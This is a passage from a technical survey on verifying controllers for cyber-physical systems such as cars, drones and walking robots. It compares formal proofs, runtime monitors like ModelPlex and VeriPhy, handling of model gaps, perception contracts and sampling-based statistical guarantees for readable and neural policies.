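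The rerun also changed the tasks slightly. In the competition, the plants move continuously, but Akinwande and colleagues replaced this motion with straight-line steps, each a tenth of a second long for the quadrotor. They warn that a tool's performance on one version doesn't necessarily carry over to the other. The 3.5-second proof for attitude control also covers only the stepped model, not the motion between steps.

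Docking is the odd one out because its plant is linear and has only four variables. This is the task on which no 2025 competition entry had certified the full start region. That region is large, with each position coordinate anywhere from 70 to 106 metres and each velocity component up to 0.28 m/s in either direction. The spacecraft must also obey a speed limit that tightens as it approaches:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance.

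At the nearest corner of the start region, 99 metres away, the speed limit is 0.403 m/s and the fastest permitted starting speed is 0.396 m/s. The closed loop therefore begins with a margin of only 0.007 m/s, and an enclosure error larger than that can cause a false alarm. So a narrow safety margin can make a proof hard even if the plant is simple.

### Which half of the loop costs more?

Replacing a neural network with a readable program simplifies the controller but leaves the plant's equations unchanged, so the benefit depends on how much of the verification time was spent on the network. A program that takes no time to analyse makes the proof ten times as fast if bounding the network took 90% of that time, but saves only a tenth of the time if it took 10%.

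When the plant is small, the controller's part of the proof can take a lot of computation. Wang and Zhu verified their quadrotor program about 300 times as fast as a neural network for the same task, although on MountainCar the network was faster to verify. Kresse and colleagues obtained a verified cruise controller about 70 times as fast with Boolean circuits as with neural networks, and their repaired circuits also passed verification on the docking task.

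None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the controller, because each used different verifiers for the two kinds of controller. The cruise-control times also include retraining. A fair test would verify a tree and a network that perform similarly, using the same verifier, start states and horizon, first on a small plant and then on a twelve-variable drone.

The two navigation tasks in the table come closer to such a test, although both controllers are networks. The tasks have the same plant, start set, horizon and network size, and differ only in how the network was trained. CLIPPER verified the robustly trained network eight times as fast as the other, and CORA verified it 36 times as fast. Neither network is readable, so a controller's behaviour can greatly affect verification time even when its form stays the same. Robust training discourages a network from reacting strongly to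 small changes in its input, which probably keeps neighbouring runs close together. A decision tree can drive them apart if it sends neighbouring states in different directions at a threshold, as Schilling and colleagues found.

The glider is the best evidence that the plant can be the harder half of the proof. Its controller was already tiny, and replacing it with a three-leaf tree would not have removed any of the aerodynamic terms that were too many for MATLAB. Kresse and colleagues' verifier uses the controller's exact command in every cell, but they still call higher-dimensional plants the most important remaining challenge. Programs therefore seem to help most where the plant is small and its equations are simple, which is also where most researchers have tested them.

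### Finding a small tree can be hard too

The plant's half of the proof is much easier if someone has already reduced the plant to a finite list of states, with known probabilities of moving between them. Probabilistic model checking can then compute the expected reward or the chance of reaching a goal over all possible runs, without sampling. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to search for decision trees of a given size.

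In one method, a solver fixes part of a decision tree, such as its first test. A model checker then computes the best reward that any policy consistent with that part could achieve. If that reward is below the requirement, the solver discards every tree containing that part. The search ends with a tree that meets the requirement or a proof that no tree of the given size does. On one grid puzzle, the method found a five-node tree that works for every arrangement of the rocks an agent has to collect, and proved that no smaller tree does.

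The three drone benchmarks were much harder. The table gives results for trees of increasing size, with a limit of 30 minutes and 16 GB of memory. The node count includes leaves, so a five-node tree has two tests and three leaves.

| Model | States | 1 node | 3 nodes | 5 nodes | 7 to 15 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| drone-4-1 | 1,226 | no such tree (0.8 s) | no such tree (14 s) | no such tree (419 s) | no answer |
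| drone-4-2 | 1,226 | no such tree (1.0 s) | no such tree (604 s) | no answer | no answer |
| drone-8-2 | 13,042 | no such tree (3.2 s) | no answer | no answer | no answer |

An older method settled the three-node question for the largest model in 118 seconds, but it also gave no answer for bigger trees. The search therefore ended before reaching a size at which a useful tree might exist, and it did not establish how large the smallest useful tree is.

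A search for a decision tree can stop at the first tree that works, but if no tree of a given size works, it has to rule out every tree of that size. The number of states was not the main obstacle. Heck and colleagues' method found a five-node tree for a puzzle with 6,553 states in 58 seconds, and it solved another problem with 1.65 million states in under a minute, though without requiring a decision tree.

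Requiring a short program may have caused much of the difficulty here. An existing tool, PAYNT, took less than 13 seconds to find a policy for each drone model when the policy didn't have to be a tree, although the required reward may have been different. These models are also finite and don't contain the equations of flight. For a real drone, an engineer would first have to divide its continuous motion into states, which brings back the growth in cells.

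### Proving one layer at a time

An engineer can avoid much of this computation by splitting the proof into two layers. The lower layer guarantees that the drone stays within a certain distance of any suitable path. The upper layer only has to choose paths that keep at least that distance from obstacles. With ten cells per variable, three position coordinates give 1,000 cells instead of a trillion.

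Serry and colleagues developed this approach for a quadrotor with a conventional tracking controller, written as explicit formulas:

1. They prove that the tracking error stays within a bound, for a specified set of starting positions, velocities, orientations and rates of rotation.
2. A planner builds a chain of obstacle-free boxes from the start to the target, allowing for the error bound.
3. The software fits a smooth path inside this chain. It uses Bézier curves, which never leave the region spanned by a few control points. If all the control points of a segment lie in a box, the whole segment does too. The same trick bounds the speed along the path.

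The result covers every start in the specified set, but it is useful only if the error bound is tight enough. Suppose a drone with a radius of 0.2 metres has to fly through a gap one metre wide. If the tracking error is at most 0.15 metres, the planned path must stay 0.35 metres from each side, which leaves a corridor 0.3 metres wide. If the proof can guarantee only that the error is at most 0.3 metres, no corridor is left and the planner has to reject the gap, even if the drone would fly through it easily. Serry and colleagues criticise earlier stability proofs for giving error estimates that were good enough to show that the error dies away but too loose for planning.

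A programmatic policy could serve as the upper layer, for example by choosing which box to enter next. Its proof would be much smaller, but it would depend on the lower layer's proof, which assumes that the drone obeys the model's equations, starts in the specified set and receives only paths that meet certain conditions. A tree that suddenly changes its target could violate the assumption about paths. Serry and colleagues tested their method in simulation. Schilling and colleagues' quadrotor proof is also layered, but it assumes a perfect lower layer that tilts the drone instantly.

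### Contracts, smaller models and faster processors

Layers are one way to divide a system. More generally, an engineer can split it into parts and give each a contract, which states what the part guarantees as long as the other parts meet their contracts. Suppose one part of a drone's controller keeps its tilt below 20 degrees and another controls its height. At 20 degrees, the drone loses about 6% of its upward thrust. The proof for the height controller then doesn't need the equations for tilting, as long as it covers every loss between 0 and 6%. If twelve variables divide evenly into two parts, with ten cells per variable, each part has a million cells, for two million in total.

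The tilt controller may in turn rely on the height controller to supply enough thrust, so the argument could become circular. It avoids this if each controller's guarantee for the next step depends only on the other's guarantee having held up to now. This method is conservative because the height proof has to cover every pattern of tilting below 20 degrees, including patterns that never occur in flight, so it may fail for a safe drone. Contracts can also cover other agents. Mitsch and colleagues' rule for where a robot may stop assumes that people move no faster than a stated speed and react within a stated time. Nobody can prove that pedestrians will behave this way, so this remains an assumption.

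A smaller model of the plant also makes the proof easier. Kresse and colleagues' cruise-control model needs only two variables, distance and relative speed, because the car ahead keeps a constant speed. The competition's version has six, since both cars change speed and each one's air resistance depends on its own speed. The two-variable model is exact as long as the speed of the car ahead stays constant. Most reductions are approximate, so the proof needs a bound on the difference between the small model and the full one, and the verifier adds that bound to its sets at every step. For example, the glider's simplified equations leave out an effect of rotation, so a proof about them covers the original equations only if someone bounds that effect.

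Using graphics processors requires no new assumption about the plant. CLIPPER, which uses them, was between 3.5 and 1,000 times as fast as two earlier tools that solve the same kind of problem by searching through combinations of choices. Part of the speedup comes from better algorithms, and the experiments don't separate their effect from that of the hardware. Kresse and colleagues chose fairly coarse bounds on the plant's motion because a graphics processor can compute them quickly, but coarse bounds cause more false alarms. Checking only a sample of runs avoids the growth in computation with dimension, but it gives only a statistical guarantee.

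The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, so even a thousandfold speedup has a limited effect. At ten cells per variable, it allows three more variables, which would take CartPole's four to seven, still short of a quadrotor's twelve.

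## Does a proof about a model hold for the real machine?

A car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 36.0 metres away, the shortest distance at which the braking rule lets it accelerate. The proof behind the rule assumes that the brakes slow the car at 6 m/s², but the road is wet and they manage only 4.5. The car accelerates for one more cycle of 0.1 seconds, which brings it 2.0 metres closer and raises its speed to 20.2 m/s. It then brakes as hard as it can, but it needs 45.3 metres to stop and has only 34.0. The square of its speed when it reaches the obstacle is

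20.2² − 2 × 4.5 × 34.0 ≈ 102,

so it hits the obstacle at about 10 m/s, or 36 km/h.

In the stop-sign example, the proof is correct, but for a car with better brakes than the real one. The model gap is the difference between the equations in a proof and the behaviour of the real machine. Readable policies have this gap as much as neural ones do, although an engineer can at least find the 6 in a readable rule and change it.

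### Building the gap into the model

To cover the wet road, an engineer can replace the fixed braking rate in the model with a range. The equation v′ = −6 becomes

−6 ≤ v′ ≤ −4.5,

and the proof must then hold however the braking rate varies within these limits. The deviations that a model permits form its disturbance set. For the braking rule, the worst case is a constant 4.5 m/s², which raises the distance for accelerating at 20 m/s from 36.0 to 47.3 metres.

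Sensor error works in a similar way. If the speed reading can be off by 0.3 m/s and the distance reading by 0.5 metres, the rule has to assume the car is faster and closer than the sensors indicate.

Small delays can cause a collision. If a single control cycle takes 0.3 seconds instead of 0.1, a car that starts accelerating at 36.0 metres hits the obstacle at about 8 m/s, even on a dry road. Brakes that respond 0.2 seconds late have the same effect if the engine keeps accelerating the car during the delay.

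| What the proof allows for | Distance needed to accelerate at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| only the original model | 36.0 m |
| sensor errors of up to 0.5 m and 0.3 m/s | 37.6 m |
| control cycles of up to 0.3 s | 41.5 m |
| brakes as weak as 4.5 m/s² | 47.3 m |
| all of these together | 55.2 m |

The model also has to cap commands at the real actuator's limits. A policy may command braking at 8 m/s², but if the brakes can't deliver that, a proof that assumes they can doesn't hold for the real car. With a PID controller, the cap also affects later cycles, because the accumulated error can keep growing while the actuator is at its limit.

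Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, combine several of these allowances in one rule for a water tank. The tank holds at most m litres, and the controller sets the inflow f at least once every ε seconds. In the ideal model, the tank can't overflow if f is at most (m − x)/ε, where x is the present level. Their extended model allows for a level reading xₛ that is off by up to u, a clock that runs slow by up to a fraction c, and a pipe that delivers up to d times the requested flow. The limit becomes

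f ≤ (m − xₛ − u)(1 − c) / (d·ε).

Suppose the sensor reading shows room for 0.5 litres and the controller runs once a second. The ideal rule permits 0.5 litres per second. With a sensor error of 0.05 litres, a clock that runs 2% slow and a pipe that delivers 10% too much, the limit falls to 0.40 litres per second.

Wider bounds make the controller more cautious. A car that always allows for a wet road keeps 11 metres more than it needs on a dry one. To allow for ice, with braking at only 1 m/s², it would need 206 metres before it could accelerate, which would make it useless in traffic. Wider bounds also make the proof harder. The bounds should therefore be wide enough to cover the real machine's behaviour, but not much wider.

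### Testing the bounds on recordings

Engineers can compare a disturbance set with recorded behaviour. One such test, reachset conformance, works as follows:

1. The machine runs under realistic conditions while software records the sensor readings and commands.
2. For each stretch of the recording, the software takes all the true states that the first reading allows. It applies the recorded commands to the model and computes every state that the disturbance set lets the model reach.
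3. It enlarges this set by the sensor error and checks whether the next reading lies inside.
4. If a reading lies outside, the engineer has to enlarge the disturbance set and redo the proof.

Suppose a car brakes for one second from a measured 20 m/s. If braking is between 4.5 and 6 m/s² and speed readings may be off by 0.3 m/s, the model allows a final reading between 13.4 and 16.1 m/s. A reading of 17 would refute the assumed range. The test needs the full second because, after a single cycle of 0.1 seconds, the speeds under wet and dry braking differ by only 0.15 m/s, which is less than the sensor error.

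Passing the test doesn't show that the set is large enough for every future run, because the recording may not include a stronger gust or a smoother road. The result also depends on what the engineer compares with the model.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback Completion Certificates for Repeated Dwell Tasks with Time Windows*, tested a planning proof on a simulated quadrotor. The proof used a simplified model and a bound on the model's error at each step. In most of the flights, the drone had to visit two inspection stations within fixed time windows despite wind. Over 56 flights and 13,440 steps, the largest error was 34.3% of its bound, so the bound was almost three times as large as these flights required.

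A generous bound makes it harder to prove that a flight will succeed. Sun and colleagues' main controller met every time window in all 12 of its patrol flights, but only eight of those flights started from a state with a guarantee. The bound may not explain all four missing guarantees, since some may result from how the method divides the states into cells.

The patrols also ran in a physics simulator, MuJoCo, with only three start positions and four wind patterns. The measured error is therefore the difference between a simple model and a more detailed one. A real drone could differ from both, and Sun and colleagues say claims about hardware would need more evidence.

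### Monitors derived from the proof

Old recordings can't show whether a model's assumptions hold now, such as whether the road under a car is dry. ModelPlex, Mitsch and Platzer's method in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, turns a verified model into checks that run on the machine while it operates.

ModelPlex checks whether the model could have produced the step that the real machine has just taken. A monitor for the safety property itself would detect an overflowing tank only after it had overflowed. A monitor for the invariant would also be too late, because the proof covers the fallback controller only while the plant is still inside the invariant.

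For the ideal water tank, let x₀ be the previous level, x the present one and t the time between the two readings. The check is

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x₀)/ε,  x = x₀ + f·t,  x₀ ≥ 0,  x ≥ 0  and  0 ≤ t ≤ ε.

The conditions test whether the controller chose a permitted flow, whether the level changed as that flow predicts, and whether the controller ran on time. To derive them, the theorem prover starts from a formula stating that some run of the model leads from the earlier state to the present one, and rewrites it until only arithmetic remains. This is done in advance, so the machine only has to insert its readings and check the result. Every rewriting step is part of a proof, so if the readings pass the check, a matching run of the model must exist.

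No real tank would satisfy x = x₀ + f·t exactly, so a practical monitor uses the model with disturbances. It accepts a reading if some disturbance within the bounds explains it. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to plants whose sensors reveal only part of the state.

ModelPlex produces three monitors:

- The controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the actuator and replaces a forbidden one with a fallback action from the verified model.
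- The model monitor compares the last two states with the model, as in the tank example.
- The prediction monitor checks whether the plant would still be inside the invariant after the next cycle, even if it deviated from the model by a bounded amount.

None of them prevents the collision on the wet road. The controller monitor lets the car accelerate 36.0 metres from the obstacle because the rule permits it. The prediction monitor also allows this, since a wet road doesn't change how the car accelerates, and after one more cycle the car is still just inside the invariant for good brakes. The model monitor can raise an alarm only after the first cycle of braking, when the speed has fallen by 0.45 m/s instead of 0.6, and only if the sensor can resolve the difference. By then the car is 32.0 metres from the obstacle and needs 43.3 metres to stop. If the car had braked 100 metres from the obstacle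 on the same road, the alarm would have come in time.

A monitor can therefore detect that the model is wrong when there is too little room left to react. The fallback action is safe on a wet road only if its own proof allows for weak brakes, so the engineer still has to include weak braking in the disturbance set. Mitsch and Platzer similarly note that if the plant can deviate from the model without limit between readings, no monitor can guarantee safety and the fallback is only a best effort.

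Monitors are still useful for faults that develop slowly or appear early, such as a leaking valve. ModelPlex monitors also cover more than Simplex, an older design that switches from an unverified controller to a verified one when necessary. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex monitors, unlike Simplex, come with proofs and check the plant as well as the controller.

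### From real numbers to machine code

Proofs usually treat speeds and distances as real numbers with unlimited precision, but a processor rounds them. A tiny rounding error can send an input to the wrong leaf of a decision tree, where the action may be the opposite of the correct one. A compiler can also introduce faults into a correct program.

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, built a chain of tools that carries a proof all the way to the processor:

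1. The user proves the model safe in KeYmaera X.
2. ModelPlex derives the monitors, and the software builds a program around them that can run any controller and override it. A separate proof checker can confirm the safety proof of this program, which took 6.5 seconds for their example.
3. Each real number becomes a pair of 32-bit integers, a lower and an upper bound. A comparison of two such pairs gives "true", "false" or "unknown".
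4. CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof, translates the program into machine code.

If the robot needs 5.5 cm to drive on, and the distance to an obstacle is known only to be between 5.4 and 5.6 cm, the check returns "unknown". The program treats this as a failed check and stops the robot, so rounding can make the robot too cautious but not unsafe.

Bohrer and colleagues tested the result on a GoPiGo3, a small wheeled robot with a laser distance sensor. The robot may drive only if its distance from the obstacle is at least its top speed times the longest control cycle. At 25 cm/s and 220 milliseconds, this is 5.5 cm. Their units avoid rounding, because 250 mm/s times 220 milliseconds is exactly 55,000 micrometres. They also ran a deliberately faulty controller that jumped to full speed near the obstacle. The fallback took over when the robot was about 4.6 cm from the obstacle,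 and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from it.

Bohrer and colleagues had to handle several differences between the hardware and the model. The model lets the robot stop instantly, but the real one needs about 2.5 cm, so they built this margin into the distance reading. The correctness theorem for the compiled program assumes exact sensor readings, but the real sensor could be off by 3 cm in either direction. They added a margin of about 3 cm for this, and note that the number pairs could in principle represent sensor error too. Control cycles took between 180 and 220 milliseconds, so the longest matched the 220 milliseconds used in their simulations, and any longer cycle would trigger the plant monitor.

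When that monitor raises an alarm, the verified program leaves its control loop and hands over to unverified recovery code, with no guarantee of safety. Some sensor faults don't trigger an alarm. The sensor detected about 94% of obstacles under typical indoor conditions. If it missed one and reported a clear path, this robot's plant monitor would accept the reading, because it rejects distances that are too short but not ones that are too long. At full speed, a single missed reading in the last 5.5 cm could cause a collision.

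The guarantee also depends on the drivers for the sensors and motors, on the software that solves the arithmetic in the proofs, and on keeping the untrusted controller out of the verified program's memory. The project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* lists later work on robots that follow waypoints. A factory policy in Structured Text would normally go through the PLC manufacturer's compiler, which VeriPhy doesn't cover.

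### Acting safely under several models

An engineer may not know which model is right but may be able to list the likely ones. For the car, these could be models with braking rates of 6, 4.5 and 3 m/s². A car travelling at 20 m/s would need 36.0, 47.3 and 70.0 metres of clear road, respectively, before it could safely accelerate. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) describes a learner that works with such a list. Each candidate model has its own safety proof and its own ModelPlex monitors.

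In every cycle, the learner may take only actions that all remaining candidates permit. It then removes any candidate whose model monitor rejects the observed result. At first the car has to keep the 70-metre distance that the weakest brakes require. If it brakes for one cycle while the obstacle is still far away, its speed falls by 0.6, 0.45 or 0.3 m/s, depending on which candidate is correct, and a precise enough sensor leaves only that candidate. Accelerating would reveal nothing about the brakes, so an active version of the method favours actions that distinguish between the candidates.

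Fulton and Platzer prove that the learner never enters an unsafe state if one of the candidate models is accurate. Observations never contradict the accurate model, so it stays on the list, and every action the learner takes is safe under that model. The guarantee applies both during and after training.

In 1,000 training episodes of simulated cruise control, where an unknown factor changed the effect of each acceleration command, the method had no safety violations. It also had 204 fewer crashes and earned more reward than an earlier method by the same group, which used a single model.

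The unknown factor stayed constant within each episode, which suits this method. On a real road, the car might rule out weak brakes on dry asphalt and then drive into the rain, so it would have to restore the full list whenever conditions might have changed. A bad speed reading could also remove the accurate model unless the monitors allow for sensor error. If the road is icy but the list stops at 3 m/s², the guarantee doesn't apply.

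Someone also has to produce the candidate models and their proofs, so Fulton and Platzer wrote a small library of automatic changes. One of them adds a disturbance to the equations of motion, tightens the controller's conditions to match and updates the proof. Their experiments had a different gap, because they translated the monitors into Python by hand. They point to verified compilation like VeriPhy's as the way to close it.

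### When the sensor is a camera

The braking rule uses the distance to the obstacle, but a camera supplies only pixels, so a neural network usually has to turn the image into a distance. The proof about the readable program does not cover that step. If the network wrongly indicates a clear road, the program will accelerate into the obstacle even though it is following its rule correctly.

A perception contract can connect the two parts. It states the conditions under which the network must work and how large its errors may be. For example, in daylight and within 100 metres, the estimated distance might be allowed to differ from the true distance by at most half a metre plus 5% of the true distance. The proof then treats the network as a sensor with a known maximum error. To ensure that the true distance is at least 36.0 metres, the rule must require an estimate of at least 38.3 metres.

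The contract must cover missed obstacles as well as inaccurate distances. Suppose it allows the network to miss an obstacle for up to five cycles in a row. Once the network has detected the obstacle, the program can fill later gaps by subtracting the distance driven since the last estimate from that estimate, but before the first detection it has no estimate to use. At 20 m/s the car covers 10 metres in five cycles, so the network's guaranteed range must extend at least 10 metres beyond the distance the rule requires.

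The part of this argument about the program is an ordinary proof, but the part about the network is much harder to prove because no equation describes every image of a street with an obstacle 40 metres ahead. Existing proofs about image networks mostly show that small changes to the pixels of a given image don't change the network's answer. Such proofs don't cover a new image of an unfamiliar obstacle.

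Engineers can test the contract on images with known distances, but the evidence has weaknesses. Consecutive camera frames look alike, so a network that misses an obstacle in one frame will probably miss it in the next. The policy may also steer the car into positions that the test images don't include. NDPS and VIPER address this second problem by training on states the program itself visits.

Fulton and colleagues suggest verifying properties that extend over time, for example that an object doesn't vanish between frames or move in a physically impossible way. These properties could also serve as run-time checks. If the estimated distance to a parked lorry jumps from 40 to 90 metres within a tenth of a second, the program can reject the new estimate and brake.

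They also describe FOSSIL, unrelated to the certificate tool of the same name, which connects images to a safety rule in the video game Road Runner. FOSSIL finds the car and the coyote by comparing the image with stored pictures. A monitor uses their positions to block dangerous moves, and a neural network that receives the whole image chooses among the rest. The monitor doesn't need the position of the bird seed, even though the player has to collect it, so only the objects that matter for safety would need a contract.

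Fulton and colleagues acknowledge that FOSSIL does not guarantee that the picture matching is correct. Stored pictures also suit a video game, which draws the same few objects repeatedly, much better than a road, where a lorry looks different in rain, at night or from behind.

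## What can sampled runs guarantee when no exact model exists?

No equation describes every image a camera may produce, and some simulators are too complicated for a verifier to analyse. An engineer can still run the closed loop many times and count the failures. This gives a statistical guarantee that, with confidence 1 − δ, the probability that a run violates the property is at most ε. Here δ is the chance that a policy with a failure probability above ε would have passed the test by luck.

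### How many runs without a failure?

Suppose that a policy fails in more than a fraction ε of its runs. The chance that N independent runs all succeed is then below (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is less than e^(−εN). To keep this chance to at most δ, the engineer needs

N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε

runs without a failure. The formula contains neither the number of state variables nor the size of the policy. A quadrotor therefore needs no more runs than a cart-pole, although each run may take longer to simulate. This is the main attraction of sampling after the exponential growth that limits proofs.

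Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% takes only 4.6 times as many runs, because δ appears inside a logarithm. Reducing ε, the bound on the failure rate, by a factor of ten takes ten times as many.

| Failure rate to rule out | Confidence | Testing needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| more than 1 run in 10,000 | 99.9999% | 138,000 runs |
| more than 12 runs in 100 million | 95% | 25 million runs |
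| more than one failure in a thousand million hours | 95% | 3 thousand million hours |

At one run per second, the first test takes about 38 hours. The second failure rate comes from the CartPole tree that failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starts. A tester would need about 25 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing that fault at least once. The third test would take 1,000 machines about 340 years of continuous running. A thousand computers, each simulating the machine 1,000 times faster than real time, could finish in 125 days, but the result would then apply to the simulator rather than the machine.

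The count also has to start again whenever the policy changes. If an engineer tests ten bad policies in turn, each with a 1% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is almost 10%. Dividing δ by ten corrects for this and requires only 50% more runs.

### Searching and testing in a loop

*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) builds statistical model checking, which tests a property on randomly sampled runs, into an evolutionary search for a policy. Each run follows a scenario, which consists of a start state and any disturbances during the run.

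1. The software samples start states and picks a small representative set of scenarios.
2. The search makes random changes to the policy's parameters, tries each change in both directions, and moves the parameters towards the versions that did better. It looks for a policy that breaks no safety rule in these scenarios and has the highest possible minimum reward.
3. The verifier tests the result on new random scenarios. A run fails if it breaks a safety rule or earns less than the promised reward.
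4. Failed scenarios join the set, and the search resumes, now judging each policy by its worst results instead of its average.
5. The loop ends when the verifier finds no failure or the computing budget runs out.

VESPA also trains on counterexamples, but it needs the plant's equations to compute the regions of states they come from, whereas SMC-ES needs only a simulator.

Curcio and colleagues set both ε and δ to 1% and tested the method on simulated walking robots with neural policies. The most difficult was Humanoid, a two-legged robot that must run without falling. The table compares the reward that SMC-ES guarantees with the best average that other researchers have reported for their networks:

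| Task | Reward guaranteed by SMC-ES | Best reported average |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 12,240 | 11,888 |
| Ant (four legs) | 6,505 | 10,133 |
| Walker2d (two legs, moving in a plane) | 6,482 | 7,397 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,763 | 4,104 |

With 1% random noise on the sensors and motors, the method still guaranteed a reward of at least 10,978 on Humanoid, which is impressive because a guaranteed minimum is harder to achieve than an average. But Curcio and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the robot never falls regardless of its initial state. Their certificate allows a fall in one run out of a hundred and applies only to start states drawn from the benchmark's usual distribution.

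They report well over 1,000 runs without a failure, although the formula above requires only about 460 for these settings. A policy that fails in 1% of runs has only a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000 in a row, so the total risk of such a policy passing by chance would stay below 1% even over 200 rounds of the loop.

The guarantee took a lot of computing. The Humanoid search ran for 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processors, which Curcio and colleagues estimate as about 10,900 hours on one processor. Training the ordinary networks took between 4 and 20 hours on one graphics processor, but the different hardware rules out an exact comparison. Most of the extra computing probably comes from the search, which has to simulate many altered versions of the policy at every step. Curcio and colleagues did not try this kind of search on programs, but a short program has far fewer constants to adjust than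 a network has weights, and hard thresholds would not stop the search because it needs no gradient.

They also tested 25 published neural policies from RL Baselines3 Zoo, a public collection. The training rewards include a bonus for staying in a healthy state, such as upright, which implies the safety property that the robot should never leave that state. Of the 25 policies, 19 failed, including all four for Humanoid. A single fall is enough to fail, so this result does not show that each policy falls in more than 1% of runs. A policy with a 0.1% chance of falling in each run would fail a 1,000-run test 63% of the time. Still, people who choose these policies for their high average scores could not tell from the scores that most of them sometimes fall.

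### Known equations, unknown disturbances

An engineer may have good equations for a drone but not know how often strong gusts occur. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, combine the known equations with a sample of measured disturbances. They look for a function h, similar to a barrier certificate, that is zero or negative in every unsafe state and satisfies

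h(next state) ≥ 0.99 × h(present state)

for every safe state and every sampled disturbance. If h is positive now, no sampled disturbance can make it zero or negative at the next step. The region where h is positive therefore acts like an invariant, except that a disturbance missing from the sample might push the plant out of it.

The number of samples determines how likely this is. If h has m adjustable coefficients, then

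M ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + m)

samples are enough to guarantee, with confidence 1 − δ, that the plant stays in the region for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. The term m is there because the software fits h to the same samples that it uses as evidence. A fourth-degree polynomial in two variables has 15 coefficients, so with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001 it needs about 4,400 samples. Testing a fixed policy to the same standard would take about 690 runs.

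In one example with these settings, the guarantee over five steps is 0.99⁵, or about 95%, with 99.9% confidence. The region covers 65% of the safe set, while the region that Wu and colleagues could prove safe against every possible disturbance covers 45%. But the guarantee weakens quickly, falling to 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, after 200 steps. A 99% guarantee over 200 steps would need about 880,000 samples, each of which adds a condition to the optimisation problem. The computation took nearly eight minutes with 4,400 samples. For a model of a jet engine, the method found no region, even with ε as high as 0.99. None of the ten examples has more than six state variables.

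The policy is part of the equations for the next state, so this method does not treat it as a black box. A policy written as a short formula would keep those equations simple. A decision tree would not fit the method as it stands, because Wu and colleagues assume that the next state depends continuously on the present one, and a tree's commands jump from one value to another.

### Scoring runs against rules about time

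A regulator may have neither the system's equations nor the policy's code. In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) propose that the regulator write safety rules in signal temporal logic and score recorded runs against them. Each score is a margin, positive if the run obeys the rule and negative if it breaks it. For a speed limit of 90 km/h, the margin is 90 minus the highest speed in the run. The regulator then uses the average margin, the worst margin and the average among failed runs to tell the designers what to improve.

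Sakano and colleagues tried this on a neural policy for the video game Mario Kart, using 100 runs from before retraining and 100 from after. For the retraining, the designers increased the penalties for speeding and leaving the track.

| Rule | Runs that obeyed it before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stay below 90 km/h | 30% | 83% |
| After leaving the track, return within 60 time steps | 8% | 99% |
| After starting a sharp turn, do not accelerate until it is nearly over | 87% | 95% |

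These are observed frequencies, and Sakano and colleagues give no confidence bound. One failure in 100 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 4.7%. The runs used the same track and conditions, and differed only because the network chooses its actions partly at random. A deterministic program could repeat the same run 100 times in such a test, so a tester would have to vary the start states or conditions.

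A second experiment used a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot3. Sakano and colleagues claim a 27% improvement in smooth driving on the real robot, but that figure matches the rise in their simulated runs, where the share that obeyed the rule went from 9% to 36%. For the real robot, they show smoother paths but don't report how many runs obeyed the rule.

Choosing runs more carefully can reveal where a policy is weak. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) train a network to compress camera-like images of the plant into a few numbers. In this compressed space, they fit a strict and a generous boundary around the states that seem safe. They then train the policy further from start states that tend to lead into the zone between the boundaries, where its safety is uncertain.

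With 1,000 runs and δ = 0.001, extra training from chosen start states narrowed the bounds on the probability of a violation from 21–48% to 10–15% for CartPole and from 11–41% to 9–18% for Ant. Extra training without chosen start states left the bounds at 21–43% and 20–45%, respectively. Counting failures in 1,000 runs would give an interval at most about ten percentage points wide, so the method's main benefit is helping to locate the unsafe states. Even after training from chosen start states, the CartPole policy may fail in 15% of runs, which is far from safe.

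### What a readable program still offers

Except for the method of Wu and colleagues, these approaches use only the behavior of the closed loop. A tree with three leaves therefore needs the same 138,000 runs as a network with a million weights, and nobody has to read either one. Readability doesn't improve the guarantee, but it can help with the work before and after the test.

Suppose the braking tree from the unlimited-time proof has the faulty threshold of 50 metres, and a simulated car hits the obstacle. A log of the leaf used in each cycle shows that the car was still accelerating at 53 metres and 25 m/s, when it had barely enough room to stop. The engineer can raise the threshold without changing the other rules. A log of a network's weights and commands would show the same late acceleration, but the engineer would have no single number to correct.

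A local correction also reduces the testing needed. If the software has stored each run's start state and disturbances, any run that never entered the changed leaf would unfold exactly as before, so only the other runs need repeating to check the correction. The final guarantee still needs fresh runs, because the engineer has fitted the correction to the old ones.

The engineer can also use the log to find untested rules. If none of 138,000 runs enters a certain leaf, then, with 95% confidence, fewer than one run in 46,000 would enter it. The engineer can examine that leaf by hand or replace its action with a cautious one, such as full braking. In Chang and Khan's recovered PLC programs, most errors were in branches that the recordings had never exercised.

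Testers could go further and sample region by region. If one run in 10,000 enters a particular leaf of a decision tree and 1% of those runs then fail, ordinary testing would need about 3 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of these failures. About 300 runs may be enough if the tester can start the simulator inside the box of states that the leaf covers. A decision tree specifies the borders of such regions, whereas Prashant and Easwaran have to learn where they lie.

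To turn these results into a guarantee, the engineer has to add up, over all the leaves,

(probability of entering the leaf) × (probability of failing after entering it).

The second factor depends on where in the box the plant arrives. Starting runs evenly across the box is good for finding faults, but real runs may nearly all arrive in one corner. None of the four studies tested such a scheme on a readable program, so these savings are plausible but unproven.

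### Test runs must resemble real ones

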